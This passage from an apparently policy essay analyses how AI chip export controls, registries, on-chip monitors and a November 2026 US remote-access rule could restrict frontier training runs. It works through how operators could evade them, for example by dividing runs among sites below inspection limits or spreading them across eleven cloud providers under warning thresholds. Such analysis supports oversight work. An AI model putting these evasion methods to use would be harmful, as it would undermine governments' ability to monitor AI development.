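The four years of deployment also can't begin until the control has been developed, which CNAS says would take 18 months to four years. If capacity doubles every nine months during development, the uncontrolled stock quadruples in 18 months and grows about 40-fold in four years. Shortages of electricity or chips could slow this growth, but the chips sold during development are still likely to be a much larger problem than those in use today.

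Old chips will eventually wear out, though this may take longer than a regulator would like. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000. Owners have little reason to scrap hardware that is gaining value. If buyers learned that all new chips would carry a control, old ones might become even more valuable.

Any partial measure that can start sooner therefore has an advantage, which may be overlooked because the measure is less secure. A firmware update that covers half of today's chips next year might reduce the unmonitored stock more than a much stronger design that ships in 2030, although the update would mostly cover chips with honest owners.

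### A training run divided among many sites

An operator who cannot assemble 32,000 unmonitored chips in one building may be able to spread them across several. This is normally difficult because the chips have to exchange results after every training step. Low-communication methods reduce these exchanges by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

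A full set of changes to a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 2,000 GB and takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. That would be far too slow to do after every training step, but exchanging changes between sites twice a day would add less than 4% to the running time. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, so the operator may need more chips or more time. Barnett notes that frontier AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish improvements to these methods.

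Suppose a treaty requires inspectors only at sites with 1,000 H100s or more. An operator could divide the forbidden run among 33 sites just below that size. If the limit were 200 chips, the operator would need 161 sites, and would have to power, staff and hide each one. Lowering the limit makes evasion harder, but inspectors would also have to visit many more universities, hospitals and small companies.

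Barnett mentions a limit on the total memory of unmonitored clusters. Common training methods use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights and several other values. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s. A site with less memory than that could not train its own copy in the usual way. Its operator would have to choose a smaller model, compress the stored values, or divide each copy between sites, which needs much more communication. Internet providers might notice that traffic, although a competent operator could disguise it.

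Dividing a run among cloud providers is easier, because the customer does not have to buy any chips. The 10^26 run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for each provider to count the hours a customer uses and issue a warning at a set fraction of the threshold, without examining the customer's code. If the warning came at 10%, a customer could spread the work evenly over eleven providers and never trigger it. Each provider's billing records cover only its own service, and Ansari adds that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when the work is divided this way. To detect the run, providers would have to combine their totals, including across borders, and establish that eleven customers with different names were the same company.

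### Registries and inspections

A registry would record every AI chip at the factory and then each sale, move and disposal. The chip would need no new function beyond a reliable identity. Barnett considers registering new chips much easier than registering those already sold, because very few factories make advanced AI chips. Barnett also recommends steering small buyers towards cloud services, so that fewer organisations hold their own chips.

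Nobody has such a record today. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional committee that the company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres. Business Today reports that Huang said Nvidia had very little visibility beyond its direct customers. A registry would have to bind every company in the chain, including resellers in countries that may not want to help.

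Simple counting revealed a discrepancy at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch cites, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China, and some may have been in storage. But the discrepancy gave investigators a specific question to ask, and Nvidia suspended shipments after its staff could not open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia.

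Officials can also compare a data centre's electricity use with the number of chips it reports. A data centre with fifty thousand H200s, at 700 watts each, would need about 70 megawatts in total. If a company that reports that many chips uses only 20 megawatts, most of them are idle or somewhere else. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, which would let officials make this comparison.

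An exporter could check before delivery whether a buyer has enough data-centre capacity for its order. In the Supermicro case, US officials told reporters that Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai buyer, OBON, lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers required. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* quotes Nvidia's reply that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a warning sign. Companies do often order servers before a building is ready, but an exporter could deliver the servers in stages as the power becomes available.

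Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about and may enter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* so far covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government can account for much of the rest with sales records and site visits. Military data centres are harder to check because a state may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. Barnett adds that governments expecting a treaty may build up secret stocks of chips before it takes effect.

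Even if the registry accounted for 99% of 22 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1% would be enough for almost seven runs of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out even one such run, the registry would have to account for more than 99.8% of the chips, unless inspectors could show that the missing chips were split among different owners.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting chips abroad became common because of how the United States wrote its export rules. From October 2023, companies could not export advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not clearly cover a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

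The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo with more than 12 million units of computing power on the US government's scale of processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Anyone who knows that a data centre does this, or will do so, needs a licence to supply it with advanced chips.

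That limit is low enough to obstruct large training runs. A customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in 90 days without exceeding the limit at any data centre, it would have to rent from about 43 of them. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. It is less clear whether this covers unrelated companies' data centres that are connected only by a customer's own software. The limit does much less to restrict the use of trained models, since 750 chips could run more than 90 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

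According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already in a foreign data centre, which can need a new authorisation if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Covering existing chips is an advantage over hardware controls, which often cannot do this for chips already sold.

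Enforcement depends on customer checks. Exporters have to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including how it checks who owns them, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks should catch Chinese companies that rent under their own names, but they will catch fewer that use a shell company, especially if the shell company rents through another intermediary.

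The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report listing each shipment's product, quantity, destination and owner. These reports are the start of a registry, but they don't track chips after delivery.

A court could still weaken the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, so a data centre might argue that BIS lacks this authority. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and a dishonest customer could describe its work that way. Detecting the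 false description would take the kind of workload evidence that telemetry provides.

### Whether partial coverage is worth having

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and that algorithmic progress has already made chips a weaker lever. It proposes combining limits on training compute with controls on who may use models and checks on cloud customers, because getting around all three takes much more effort than getting around one. Critics of hardware controls sometimes draw a stronger conclusion, that any unmonitored supply of chips proves the controls useless.

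Prices offer some evidence of that effort. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a premium of $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 H100. The premium also limits how useful a stronger control can be, because buyers will choose smuggled chips once defeating the control costs more than the premium. From that point, spending on customs officers and registries will probably do more than spending on tamper sensors.

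The analyst Poe Zhao said that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, according to an AFP report carried by Head Topics, *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

It is uncertain how much delay such costs cause. Epoch estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Yet a Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best American products. Supporters can reply that Chinese companies might have been ahead if they had been able to buy freely, but nobody can test this. Still, the small gap is a reason to doubt that scarcer, more expensive chips alone will keep a capability out of reach for years.

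Barnett's analysis treats incomplete coverage as more dangerous because some losses are permanent. It lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies each by how easily they could reverse it. If operators defeat the monitors on their chips, the loss counts as reversible, since governments could switch to stricter inspections or disconnect the chips. The spread of untracked hardware is difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model's weights are almost impossible to reverse.

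By that ranking, recording who owns existing chips is more urgent than perfecting the controls built into future ones. It also takes little effort while five companies own most of the chips. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and recommends acting early for that reason. A government less worried about catastrophe could reasonably object to restrictions on research or small buyers, but it would need much the same ownership records to enforce its export controls.
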